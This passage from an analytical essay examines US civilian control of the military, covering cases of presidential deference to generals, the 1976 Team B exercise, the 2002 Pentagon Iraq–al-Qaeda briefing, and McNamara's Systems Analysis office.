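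In 2016 Obama considered a no-first-use promise again, along with cuts to land-based missiles. His science adviser's office had worked out ways to spend less on new missiles. When Obama asked Defense Secretary Ash Carter to analyze specific cuts, Carter at first refused, saying the size of the arsenal was already set. Carter also opposed the no-first-use promise, as did the secretaries of state and energy. All three were civilians, and General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, played only a minor part in the decisive meeting, so it is hard to call this deference to the military.

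Friend and Weiner reply that Obama overruled cabinet members on other matters, such as when he repeatedly cut the defense budget against Gates's wishes. But Admiral Mike Mullen, then the chairman, had said publicly that defense spending should help reduce the deficit. Obama may have found it easier to overrule a secretary with some support from the top officer.

### How often do civilians win?

These cases show that presidents sometimes give way to the military even when other experts support the president's position. They can't show how often this happens, because Friend and Weiner chose fields in which the military got what it wanted. Suppose presidents with rival experts overruled the military in six out of ten disputes, and presidents without them in one out of ten. Outside advice would then make a large difference, but a study of only the disputes the military won would find deference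 whether or not presidents had that advice. The cases therefore don't support Friend and Weiner's conclusion that bringing other experts into the debate is unlikely to strengthen civilian control.

They also count a president as deferring whenever policy ends up where the military wanted it, whether the president gave way under pressure, had no strong opinion, or decided that the officers were right. Obama does not seem to have changed his mind about nuclear weapons, since he returned to the same ideas six years later, but he may well have changed it about cyber attacks.

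Civilians often prevail, as they did in most of the disputes over the use of force that Tier studied. The best-known recent example is Biden's decision in April 2021 to withdraw the last American troops from Afghanistan. Obama and Donald Trump had promised to wind down the war but kept troops there on military advice. In September 2021, after the Taliban had taken Kabul and the Americans had left, General Kenneth McKenzie, who oversaw the war from Central Command, told senators that he had recommended keeping 2,500 troops there.

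Payne suggests that Biden's experience as two-time chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee made it easier for him to overcome the military's resistance. Biden had also argued for a much smaller mission in 2009. If Payne is right, the knowledge that helped the president overrule the military was his own, not a rival adviser's. Politics probably helped too. Trump had also wanted to leave, so Republicans were in a weak position to attack the decision itself.

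Overruling his generals may still have hurt Biden politically. Confidence in the presidency fell from 38 percent in June 2021 to 23 percent a year later, according to Gallup (2026). Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* lists the withdrawal from Afghanistan and high inflation among several likely reasons for low confidence in institutions. Voters may have been reacting more to the chaotic evacuation than to Biden's decision to overrule his generals.

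### What does it cost to overrule a general?

Friend and Weiner suggest that civilians most likely defer because opposing officers is politically damaging and agreeing with them is useful. They also mention that a military organization with a strong sense of mission may be persuasive, and that busy civilians may trust officers and turn to other things.

Survey experiments support part of the political explanation. Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2013), in *Listening to the Generals*, interviewed 5,500 Americans in the summer of 2012 and found that officers' public views measurably affected support for using force abroad. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, reported experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews, in which only some respondents learned what senior officers thought of a proposed intervention. Learning that the officers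 opposed it increased opposition more than learning that they favored it increased support. Payne puts the largest effect of military opposition at 7 percent.

That is enough to turn a narrow majority into a minority, but not to end majority support for a popular policy. Golby and colleagues also found that officers' opinions mattered mainly because they affected whether people saw a mission as legitimate, and less because they affected whether people expected it to succeed.

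These experiments do not fit the three cases very well. Few voters follow nuclear targeting, and voters would probably never have known if Obama had refused to launch a secret cyber attack. If politics explains those decisions, the pressure more likely came from inside the government or from Congress, as in Kaplan's account of Obama trying to keep the chiefs' support for other policies. Electoral pressure did not always involve the military's prestige. Before the 2012 election, Obama put off cutting some land-based missiles because a Democratic senator from Montana might have lost his seat over the cuts.

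Americans like the idea of a president who listens to generals. Payne cites a survey in which 83 percent of civilians said that in wartime the president should basically follow the generals' advice, up from 67 percent in 1998. In *No Right to Be Wrong*, Krebs, Ralston and Rapport (2021) concluded from a June 2019 survey that Americans do not accept the basic premises of civilian control. A little over 45 percent of respondents thought the president should follow senior officers' advice on using forces in battle even if he disagreed. The questions differ, but the lower number suggests that many people who want a president to listen to generals do not want the generals to decide.

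People are also more likely to want the president to defer to the generals when the other party holds the White House than when their own does. A president therefore risks most by overruling the generals when they agree with the opposition. Bush was in that position before the 2006 elections, when both his generals and leading Democrats opposed sending more troops to Iraq.

Trust in the military has fallen far since then. The *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (Reagan Institute, 2026), conducted just after the November midterms, found it at its lowest level since the survey began. *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026) reports that 41 percent of Americans have "a great deal" of confidence in the military, down from 70 percent in 2018. Fewer Americans also believe the military can stay above partisan politics.

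Trust in presidents has fallen along with trust in the military, so a president who quarrels with generals in public is at almost the same disadvantage as Bush was. During the Iraq War, an average of 76 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military and 40 percent in the presidency, a gap of 36 points. By the same measure, Gallup found 61 percent and 27 percent in June 2026, a gap of 34. The gap is much smaller among Trump's own supporters. Among Republicans, 88 percent had confidence in the military and 74 percent in the presidency, compared with 61 and 20 percent among independents.

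### How presidents avoid the cost

Payne interviewed dozens of officials and officers, including three coalition commanders, about how Bush and Obama dealt with opposition from the military during the Iraq War. Deferring was one of four strategies. Payne expects a president's choice among them to depend mainly on how strongly the president feels about the issue and how far apart the president and the military are.

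| Strategy | When Payne expects it | Example from Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring: accept the military's preference | Weak preference, wide gap | Bush backed General George Casey's plan through the summer of 2006 |
| Horse-trading: compromise, or offer something else in return | Weak preference, narrow gap | Bush offered the chiefs a larger army and Marine Corps |
| Side-stepping: go around the officers who object | Strong preference, wide gap | Obama turned to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 2011 |
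| Stacking the deck: steer officers toward the desired advice | Strong preference, narrow gap | Gates pressed General David Petraeus in 2007 to propose a modest withdrawal |

Bush's deference in 2006 is better evidence than anything in the cyber case that civilians sometimes defer by choice. In a 2015 interview he confirmed that by 12 June 2006 he had concluded that Casey's plan was not working and could not work, yet he left it in place until after the midterm elections. He already knew the plan was failing, but he had no worked-out alternative until the fall, so fear of a public split with his generals was probably not his only reason for waiting.

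Steering officers also took patience, even when they were close to agreeing. Gates held several meetings with Petraeus, who reluctantly accepted the political case for bringing some troops home. Petraeus once told him, "You know, I could make your life miserable," which Gates took as a threat, but Petraeus still recommended the withdrawal.

Obama's side-stepping came in the debate over how many troops to leave in Iraq after 2011. General Lloyd Austin, the commander there, first recommended 20,000 to 24,000. After months of bargaining, the military lowered its figure to 16,000, and then Mullen wrote to the White House that 10,000 was the minimum. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman, worked with Obama's staff on options for smaller forces, and briefed them on some of his ideas without telling Mullen or Gates. In the summer of 2011, the administration settled on about 3,500 troops, plus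 another 1,500 in rotation, but all U.S. troops left by the end of the year.

Obama already had civilian advisers who wanted a small force, but an endorsement from Cartwright, a four-star general, made it harder for critics to say that the president had ignored the military. Friend and Weiner mention no senior officer who did the same for Obama's nuclear proposals, although a former secretary of defense supported a no-first-use promise. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a president who wants to overrule the chiefs gets more political help from a dissenting officer than from a civilian expert. That officer may not give the best advice. Mullen thought several of Cartwright's ideas were "half-baked" and said Cartwright didn't know much about fighting wars.

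### What can more information change?

Other experts can help a president find out whether a military objection is sound. In the targeting review, Obama's staff learned that the military could do its job with fewer warheads. Without that finding, Obama could not have known whether the cuts would reduce security or only lose him the chiefs' approval. But the finding did not oblige the chiefs to support the cuts in public, and it did not make their opposition any less damaging.

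In their 2013 report, Golby and colleagues recommended having officers testify to Congress more often, so that the public would hear "measured and qualified advice" instead of a simple yes or no. One senator could then have asked Kehler whether a smaller arsenal would cover the necessary targets, and another could have asked whether he favored cutting it without Russia. His answer to the second question would probably have made the news.

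## Does a second team of analysts correct the first?

Obama's staff learned about nuclear targeting by getting the military to redo its own analysis. A leader who doubts the first group of experts can also give the same evidence to a second team to see whether it reaches different conclusions, which is called competitive analysis. The United States tried this in 1976 with evidence about Soviet nuclear forces, and the Pentagon did something similar in 2002 with reports about Iraq and al-Qaeda.

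### Who asked for Team B?

The American intelligence agencies regularly wrote a joint forecast of Soviet nuclear forces as one of their National Intelligence Estimates. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought these estimates had underrated the progress of Soviet weapons. That August its chairman, George Anderson, the admiral who had headed the navy during the Cuban missile crisis, proposed a competitive analysis to President Gerald Ford. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the director of central intelligence, William Colby, suggested that the board first examine an estimate then under way. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again for a competitive analysis in April 1976. Colby's successor, George H.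 W. Bush, agreed.

Team B consisted of three outside panels, one each on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet defenses against low-flying bombers, and Soviet objectives. Members of the advisory board helped choose the panelists. "Team A" was the agencies' own analysts, who had already begun that year's estimate and had many more subjects to cover.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives. Its other members included the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt, and Paul Wolfowitz, then an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was one of its advisers. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledged that the selection had deliberately favored analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The panel was asked to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates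 held, but not whether they might be less ambitious.

The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) record that on 18 August the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief." They also agreed that the current estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, though the full library of documents they had ordered was not due for another five days. They could request more material and question officials, but they had only twelve weeks, and several offered just a day or two a week. They later admitted that this was too little time.

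The panel's members did argue among themselves. Graham thought the Soviets were building forces to fight a war, with deterrence as a side benefit, while Vogt thought they would rather avoid war. In September the panel discussed whether the Soviets might develop missiles with a low flight path, which would give less warning of an attack. Vogt asked why the Soviets wouldn't want such missiles. Wolfowitz suggested that the Soviets routinely concealed important capabilities. General Jasper Welch, another adviser, replied that they had little to gain by concealment in this case.

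### What the senators found

The two sides worked mostly apart until the panels had written their first drafts, and then met formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported on the episode in February 1978. It considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and thought past estimates would have benefited from it. It judged that the two technical panels had made a constructive contribution, with real give-and-take between them and the government's analysts.

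The committee was much more critical of the panel on objectives. The panel's members represented only one segment of opinion, which the committee believed had determined the outcome in advance. They spent much of their effort criticizing old estimates, although the advisory board and the director of central intelligence had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the new estimate. The agencies made matters worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents. Someone the committee could not identify also leaked details to the press, which printed garbled and one-sided accounts.

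It recommended more outside reviews, but by broadly representative groups under closer supervision. It also wanted the estimates to state disagreements openly, with the assumptions and evidence behind each view.

Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart, a Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates gloomier. He pointed out that the agencies already had a right to dissent in the estimates, and that in 1976 the Defense Department had more members on Team A than the CIA or the State Department.

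Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, saw nothing wrong with a one-sided panel. He thought that if the aim was to learn why the estimates had gone wrong, it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962, he said, would have needed people who doubted the "missile gap," the supposed Soviet lead that had alarmed Americans a few years earlier. He also thought outsiders could make committees face problems in arguments they had grown comfortable with.

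Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which team was correct. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can rank two estimates without looking at the facts. He also thought the agencies' right to dissent mattered less than it seemed, since for years their dissents had appeared only in small footnotes.

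### Who was right about the Soviet Union?

Wallop's standard is reasonable, and later evidence lets us apply it to part of the dispute. The accuracy panel believed the estimate underrated Soviet guidance instruments. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, compared such American judgments with Soviet documents in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). He found that the Soviet missiles of the 1970s were considerably less accurate than American intelligence had thought, and that the Soviet Union could not have destroyed the American missile force in a first strike. The panel had therefore argued for changing the estimate in the wrong direction.

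This weakens the Senate committee's praise for the technical panels. The committee had judged them by how well they argued with the government's analysts, but a good debate can still produce a less accurate estimate. Roland Herbst, who spoke for the accuracy panel, told the other panels in September 1976 that there was no data on the quality of the guidance systems in two of the most important new missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. A second team given the same evidence could not supply the missing data.

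Podvig's findings are less decisive about Soviet objectives. Pipes's panel wrote about what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve and explicitly left aside their chances of success. A government may want to be able to win a nuclear war even if its missiles aren't good enough. But the panel also thought Soviet leaders might feel this ability was within their grasp, which is harder to believe if their own records showed how inaccurate the missiles were. The panel warned of a possible threat peaking "in, say, 1980 to 1983." Those years passed without a nuclear confrontation like the one over Cuba, although a warning about a possibility is hard to prove wrong.

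The defenders' best evidence is the agencies' earlier record. According to Wallop, the agencies first predicted that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that they would not greatly exceed it, and both predictions were wrong. The panel blamed "mirror-imaging," the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. It recommended closer study of Soviet military writings and regular reviews of past forecasts by analysts who had not written them. Both are good ideas whether or not the panel was right about Soviet aims.

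But correcting one error can lead to the opposite one. At the joint meeting in September, a participant whose name the CIA has withheld said that periods of underestimating the Soviets tended to follow periods of overestimating them. By 1976 the agencies had already begun to change course, and Team B conceded that the agencies' estimates from the last two years were more realistic. Moynihan observed in 1978 that the panel's views had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington. He took this as a point in the panel's favor, but leaks of Team B's conclusions may have helped persuade officials.

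The National Institute for Public Policy still defends the exercise. In a recent introduction to excerpts from the panel's report, it says that American assessments had become divorced from reality and that some of the same mistakes persist. The excerpts leave out the sentence about choosing members for their somber views, but readers need it to judge how surprising the panel's conclusions were.

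### Who wrote the al-Qaeda briefing?

By 2002 Wolfowitz was deputy secretary of defense under Donald Rumsfeld. That January he wrote to Douglas Feith, the under secretary for policy, that "we don't seem to be making much progress" in assembling intelligence on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Progress would have been slow if there were few links to find.

Feith's Office of Special Plans, to which many accounts attribute what followed, had a different job: planning policy for Iraq and its neighbors. Richelson (2014), in *Special Plans and Double Meanings*, uses Pentagon records to distinguish it from the team of analysts. Feith expanded his Iraq staff in the summer of 2002 because he had only two people working on the country full time. He and William Luti, who ran the new office, chose a vague name because Bush was emphasizing diplomacy, and an office with "Iraq" in its title would have looked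 like preparation for war. In July 2003 it became the office of Northern Gulf Affairs.

The work on al-Qaeda began on a much smaller scale. After the attacks of September 2001, Feith asked two people to study how terrorist groups and the states that supported them were connected. In early 2002 two naval reservists replaced them under the name Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group, and by April only one was left. Meanwhile, an analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, was reading old reports on Iraq in another of Feith's offices.

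That summer Wolfowitz ordered a briefing for Rumsfeld. Wolfowitz's special assistant prepared the slides, using work by the reservists and the DIA analyst. According to an email from that time, cited in *Iraq's Links to Terrorism*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, Wolfowitz told the assistant to tell no one about the briefing. The slides described more than a decade of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Under "known" contacts, they listed a meeting in Prague in April 2001 between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers.

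In a June 2002 paper, the CIA's counterterrorism analysts had already looked for every possible connection, because a senior official had asked what they could conclude if they stretched the evidence "to the maximum." The paper opened with a note describing the approach as "purposefully aggressive." The agency's Middle East analysts were more skeptical and thought the note didn't explain their disagreement well enough. The DIA analyst thought even this paper was too cautious and advised readers to use its contents but ignore the CIA's interpretation.

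The briefers saw Rumsfeld in early August. Wolfowitz praised them and suggested a meeting with the CIA so that the two sides could "scrub one another's arguments." On 15 August they briefed George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, but left out a slide in which they accused the agencies of "fundamental problems" in handling the evidence. Feith later said they had dropped it because of its critical tone. One of the briefers reported that the trip had been a success. Tenet had called the briefing useful, but he later said he had only been trying to end the meeting politely.

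Five days later the briefers met the agencies' analysts. Participants interviewed by Senate staff described a frank exchange. The DIA analyst declined the agency analysts' invitation to add footnotes to a new CIA paper, saying that someone working in a policy office should not write intelligence. On 16 September the briefers took their slides to Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff. They had put back the slide criticizing the agencies and added possible links from the CIA's draft. The version shown to Tenet had mentioned "one possible indication" that Iraq coordinated with al-Qaeda on the 11 September attacks, which became "some indications" in the version for Hadley and Libby.

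### Legal, authorized and inappropriate

The Pentagon's acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, presented his review of this work to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 9 February 2007, at a hearing published as *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report on the Activities* (2008). He found that Feith's office had done nothing illegal or unauthorized, but that some of its actions were inappropriate because it had produced its own intelligence assessments without always showing clearly that they differed from the agencies' consensus. Gimble thought people could present a different opinion, but should also tell decision-makers about the other side. He considered the evaluation group's earlier study of terrorist networks an appropriate use of intelligence.

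Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, called the review a "devastating condemnation." A Pentagon news story, *IG Report* (2007), emphasized that the activities were legal and authorized. Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, argued that the questions had made the CIA reread its evidence and find things it had missed. Gimble agreed that the analysts had gone back to the evidence and probably would not have done so without the questions, but he understood that they had made only minor changes.

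Feith's successors had already replied to a draft of the review in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007). They argued that Wolfowitz and Rumsfeld had ordered the work, and that three staff members had done it, not the Office of Special Plans or the evaluation group as such. They called it a critique of intelligence, not an intelligence assessment, and said senior officials already had the CIA's papers and could see that the briefing differed from them. They also pointed out that Tenet himself had told Congress of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda going back a decade, and of reports that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members. They warned that the draft's conclusions would discourage future challenges to the agencies' assessments.

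The office was right that a secretary of defense may ask for a second reading, and Tenet's statements show that the agencies had not dismissed every link. But its defense is weak for the September briefing, because although Hadley and Libby may have known that the CIA was more cautious, they could not have known how its analysts would answer a slide that Tenet had never seen. The briefers had good reason to mention the report of a meeting in Prague, for example, but not to call the meeting a known contact. As Senator Saxby Chambliss pointed out, the report came from the Czech intelligence service, which stood by its source until 2006. American analysts thought the meeting could not be verified, and Gimble said later evidence proved it had not happened.

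In June 2008 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its own findings in *Intelligence Activities Relating to Iraq Conducted by the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group*. The full title also names the Office of Special Plans, but the committee left the al-Qaeda briefing to the inspector general. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, Rockefeller (2008), the committee's chairman, told the Senate that he had overseen an investigation of secret meetings between Pentagon officials and Iranians in Rome and Paris. An Iranian exile, Manucher Ghorbanifar, had arranged the meetings. The CIA shunned him as untrustworthy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*. Rockefeller called the meetings a "rogue operation." The committee adopted the findings by ten votes to five, with minority views attached.

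Bush and his secretary of state suggested that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, but a companion report found that the intelligence did not support this. It is much less clear that the briefing led them to suggest it. Wolfowitz had been looking for links since at least January 2002, so the briefing may have reinforced what senior officials already believed more than it changed their minds.

### When does a second team inform a leader?

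A leader learns little from a second team's verdict if the team would have reached it anyway. Suppose a president thinks an estimate is equally likely to be too optimistic or about right. An open-minded panel might call it too optimistic 90 percent of the time when it is and 30 percent when it isn't. That verdict would raise the chance that the estimate is too optimistic from 50 to 75 percent. A panel of known pessimists might call it too optimistic 95 percent of the time when it is and 85 percent when it isn't, so the same verdict from them would raise the chance only to 53 percent. The president would learn more if the pessimists called the estimate about right, since the chance that it was too optimistic would then fall to 25 percent.

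Moynihan could fairly answer that leaders should pay attention to a panel's arguments, not its vote. Someone could check whether the agencies had ignored Soviet military writings, whatever Pipes's panel had expected to find. A one-sided team can therefore be useful if its opponents have the time and standing to answer it, and if the leader sees the answer. Junior analysts facing famous professors and generals lacked that standing in 1976. In August 2002 the analysts did answer the Pentagon's briefers, but Hadley and Libby received the briefing without those answers.

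Wallop wanted separate teams to each make their best case rather than seek more consensus. That would work better than sending one team of pessimists against a committee that has to represent everyone. Economists have found that advisers with opposed biases can be more useful than advisers who lean the same way. A president in 1976 could have asked for a third team to argue that the estimates exaggerated the Soviet threat. On missile accuracy, such a team would have been closer to the truth than either of the others.

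Another warning sign is a team that explains missing evidence as concealment. Wolfowitz suggested in 1976 that the Soviets might be hiding a weapon, and the 2002 slides faulted the agencies for underestimating how hard Iraq and al-Qaeda would try to hide their relationship. Governments do hide things, so neither suggestion was absurd. But if concealment can explain every gap, finding nothing never counts against the theory. In reply to Wolfowitz, Welch asked what the Soviets would gain by hiding that particular weapon, which was the right kind of test. Before a second team starts work, a leader can also ask what it would expect to find if its theory were wrong.

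Teams that want a public audience may also be less useful to a leader. In December 1976 Pipes told his colleagues that he would press for the widest possible release of their report, and he raised the possibility of using the Freedom of Information Act. He may have thought the public deserved to know, but once a panel is campaigning for its conclusions, its members find it harder to concede a point to the other side.

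Both exercises tested intelligence analysts much more than military commanders. Pipes's panel even complained that civilian agencies had softened the gloomier views of military intelligence. The outside plan for the surge in Iraq came closer to a second opinion on a commander's strategy. A fair contest over a war plan would be harder to set up, because the commander's staff controls much of the information the second team needs, such as which units are ready to fight. The president would also need someone who could read both plans and tell whether they disagreed about the enemy, the army or the purpose of the war.

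## Who on the civilian side is able to ask the questions?

The people best placed to compare two war plans for a US president work in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the mainly civilian staff that helps the secretary direct the military. Officers serve there too, but the secretary may not set up a separate military staff inside it, according to *Defense Headquarters* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

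Much of the work is dull. One official might notice that the plans for wars in Korea and the Baltic need the same transport planes. Another might check a new ship's estimated cost against what the last one cost, and a third might remember that the army promised two years ago to have a training program finished by now. Together they draft the questions the secretary takes into the meeting. Some leaders need this help more than others. Churchill could write his own questions about VICTOR, but Lyndon Johnson did not know how many men were in a battalion.

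These officials don't have to know as much as the officers. *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control*, the introduction to a set of studies of defense ministries, argues that they need enough expertise and job security to hold their own in a discussion, and that civilians who lack this knowledge tend to defer to the officers. In the economists' example, too, the president needed only a rough idea of the answer.

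### What Systems Analysis did

Robert McNamara built the best-known staff of this kind. Its head, Alain Enthoven, was an economist who had studied air force problems at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *Oral History Transcript*, Enthoven (1968) says he moved to the Defense Department in 1960, took charge of systems analysis in 1961 and became an assistant secretary in 1965.

His office tried to work out what each additional unit of force would achieve. In *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, an American Heritage interview from the mid-1980s, he called this a "flat-of-the-curve" argument. An analyst plots the money spent on a weapon against the number of targets it could destroy. The curve rises steeply at first, then flattens once the force has enough weapons for every target worth hitting.

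The office applied this to nuclear retaliation after a Soviet attack. Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* gives its estimates for warheads of one megaton that reached their targets:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| Added by the second 100 | 6 points | 13 points |

Officials had decided that the United States could deter an attack if it could kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The first hundred warheads did more than enough damage to industry but killed too few people to meet this standard. Two hundred warheads met both requirements. Each warhead after that did less and less damage for its cost.

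The analysts who calculated the curve could not calculate how much destruction would deter the Soviet government. McNamara made that judgment, and the president and Congress accepted it. A general could think deterrence required more without getting the arithmetic wrong, but because of the curve, anyone who wanted another thousand missiles had to explain what they were for.

The office also compared weapons that did the same job. The air force, led by General Curtis LeMay, wanted the B-70, a bomber that would fly higher and faster than earlier ones. Enthoven and his colleagues objected that bombers sat on a few bases, where Soviet missiles could destroy them on the ground. They preferred missiles in Polaris submarines, which the Soviets could not knock out in a surprise attack, and Minuteman missiles in scattered concrete silos. The air force answered that bombers could take off on a warning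 and turn back if it proved false. Enthoven replied that they would have to take off on a warning because they were so vulnerable. He was right about the bases, but the ability to turn back was still an advantage, since missiles could not be recalled after launch.

Enthoven thought generals were as intelligent as other professionals and, like them, preferred the tools they had trained with. When the services bargained over the budget, admirals argued for aircraft carriers and generals for bombers, but nobody of comparable rank argued for the new missile submarine. Asking the bomber generals to be more candid would not have helped, because they sincerely believed in bombers.

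Some of the office's best questions were simple. NATO planners counted divisions, so they believed that Soviet-led armies in Europe vastly outnumbered their own. When Enthoven's staff counted soldiers, tanks and guns instead, the two sides came out roughly equal. The unit names, which had also confused Johnson, had distorted NATO's whole strategy. Enthoven acknowledged in an interview with WGBH that a few people, including General Maxwell Taylor, had already doubted the official view.

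The civilians were less successful at controlling costs. Enthoven said the services deliberately understated the cost of weapons to win approval, so his office made its own estimates. McNamara also tried fixing the price of the C-5A transport plane in advance. Lockheed won with a bid far below its real costs, got into financial trouble, and joined the rest of the industry in a campaign against such contracts. Enthoven still defended the idea, noting that Boeing, which lost the competition, built the 747 at its own risk and, he said, for the price it had estimated. But the 747 nearly bankrupted Boeing, so it is a weak precedent for fixed prices.

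### Resentment and Vietnam

Many officers hated being second-guessed by young economists. Thomas White, a retired head of the air force, complained in 1963 about "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" defense intellectuals. In the OSD Historical Office's account of how the Pentagon bought weapons in the 1960s, a section on 1965 to 1968 is titled "'Systems Analysis' Becomes a Fighting Term." Enthoven reportedly told one general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. The remark was rude, but it was correct about nuclear war, and Eliot Cohen later made the broader argument that generals are often novices too.

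Part of the anger arose because Enthoven and his colleagues had changed employers. At RAND, they had advised the air force in confidence, and had even told it that Polaris was a good weapon. Air force leaders could ignore that advice, but when Enthoven's group gave it to the secretary of defense, he could cancel a bomber.

The office had much less influence on the war in Vietnam. Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of a book by Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith, says that the office's technical role kept it out of the major decisions. The chiefs dismissed the informal studies Enthoven offered, even though some dealt with the central assumptions of General William Westmoreland's strategy. These studies challenged the body counts and showed that even if the counts were right, the enemy had enough men to fight on for years. Another cast doubt on the effectiveness of the bombing.

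Enthoven later said that Westmoreland did not think he needed this kind of analysis, and compared him to surgeons who would rather not have anyone evaluate their operations. McNamara could have demanded it anyway, but he used his analysts to question budgets and weapons, not the ground strategy. When Clark Clifford questioned the chiefs in 1968, Enthoven's office supplied some of the papers for his review. The office had been able to do such work for years, but nobody with enough authority had asked for it.

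Richard Nixon took office in 1969 promising to get rid of the "whiz-kid approach," and the analysts lost much of their power. Enthoven thought they had few natural allies. People who wanted less defense spending didn't much care how the military spent the rest, and members of Congress feared that analysts might recommend closing a base or factory in their districts. The analysts' office survived under several names and is now called Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation. A later Department of Defense transition paper, the *PA&E Transition Book*, put the office's authorized staff at 157 and its past low at about 100. In 2023 the House Armed Services Committee proposed abolishing the office.

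### Did the civilian staff waste away?

In 2018 a bipartisan commission created by Congress reviewed the Pentagon's new defense strategy. Edelman, Fox and colleagues wrote in its report, *Providing for the Common Defense*, that civilian voices were "relatively muted" on central questions of defense policy and that decisions were drifting toward the military. The commissioners included Gary Roughead, a retired head of the navy, and Jack Keane, the retired general who had promoted the surge in Iraq, so the criticism did not come only from civilians.

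The commissioners were most worried about how the Pentagon divided forces among regions. When it sends an air defense unit from the Persian Gulf to Asia, a government in the Gulf learns how much American protection it can expect, even if the move looks like a scheduling decision. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs was taking a larger part in coordinating such moves, and the commissioners wanted civilians to give the guidance. The secretary and the under secretary for policy already had the legal power to do this and to review war plans, but the commissioners thought they weren't using it effectively.

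The commissioners also found that the department struggled to connect its objectives to its plans, weapons and budgets. McNamara had created Systems Analysis to make those connections.

Their warning got a mixed reception. Brookings' *Is civilian control of the military eroding?* called it counterintuitive. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2018) accepted that Defense Secretary James Mattis, a retired Marine general, probably relied more on military advice than on his civilian staff, but denied that this threatened democracy. Testimony to the Senate that November, published by the Washington think tank FDD (2018), said the problem had developed over time and did not come from one administration. It attributed this to larger military staffs, deference to officers, and limits on hiring junior policy specialists.

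In a 2020 article, former Pentagon officials Mara Karlin and Alice Hunt Friend observed that people had written a great deal about good military advice and very little about good civilian guidance. Karlin's *The Inheritance* (2022) treats weak civilian control as one of three crises left by the wars after 2001, along with the military's loss of confidence and the public's lack of interest. The National Defense University also assigns part of the book to senior officers. Friend's work with Sharon Weiner points to a different weakness, civilians' willingness to defer to the military even when they have other experts.

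People have long complained that the military has too much influence. In their 2021 article, Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn write that almost every secretary of defense since the 1940s has arrived believing that the military gained too much influence under the previous one. These secretaries can't all have been comparing their predecessor's tenure with the same earlier period of healthy civilian control.

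GAO's figures, which run to 2013, do not support the claim of "atrophy" if it means that the civilian staff shrank. The secretary's office had 2,205 authorized posts in 2001 and 2,646 in 2013, an increase of 20 percent. But most of the growth came from new offices for intelligence and business management, so it doesn't show that more people were reading war plans. Contractors did the equivalent of another 3,287 full-time jobs, though GAO doubted the quality of such data. Relying on contractors may also make it harder for an office's staff to remember what the military services promised them.

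The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, grew much faster. It had about 1,262 posts from 2005 until 2012, when it jumped to 2,599, almost as many as the secretary's office. The increase came mainly from absorbing people from a command that the Pentagon was closing, and many of them worked on training, exercises and recovering missing personnel. Totals vary with the definition. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Purple Haze* put the chiefs' organization at 4,244 people.

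An earlier case suggests that relative staff size matters less than one might expect. *How Do We Watch the Watchers?* (Alves Pimenta, 2023) reproduces figures showing that the chiefs' organization grew from 489 people in 1956 to 918 in 1960, while the rest of the secretary's staff stayed at a little over 1,700. McNamara became secretary just after this growth, yet he dominated the chiefs more than most secretaries have.

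Vacancies could also have weakened the civilians. Alves Pimenta's figures for early 2018 show civilians in 20 of the 23 leadership posts in the secretary's office and in 14 of 15 assistant secretary posts, with no officers listed in the others, which suggests only a few vacancies. The gaps were worse later. After Mattis left at the end of 2018, the Pentagon had no confirmed secretary for more than six months. From February 2020 to April 2021 it had no confirmed under secretary for policy, the official who reviews war plans. Temporary officials can ask the same questions, but officers have less reason to worry about the answers if they expect those officials to leave soon.

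The commission's warning is therefore more convincing as testimony about civilian influence than as a claim about staffing. Its members had held senior jobs and interviewed many of the people involved, but they had no measure of how often civilians had changed a plan in 2018 or earlier.

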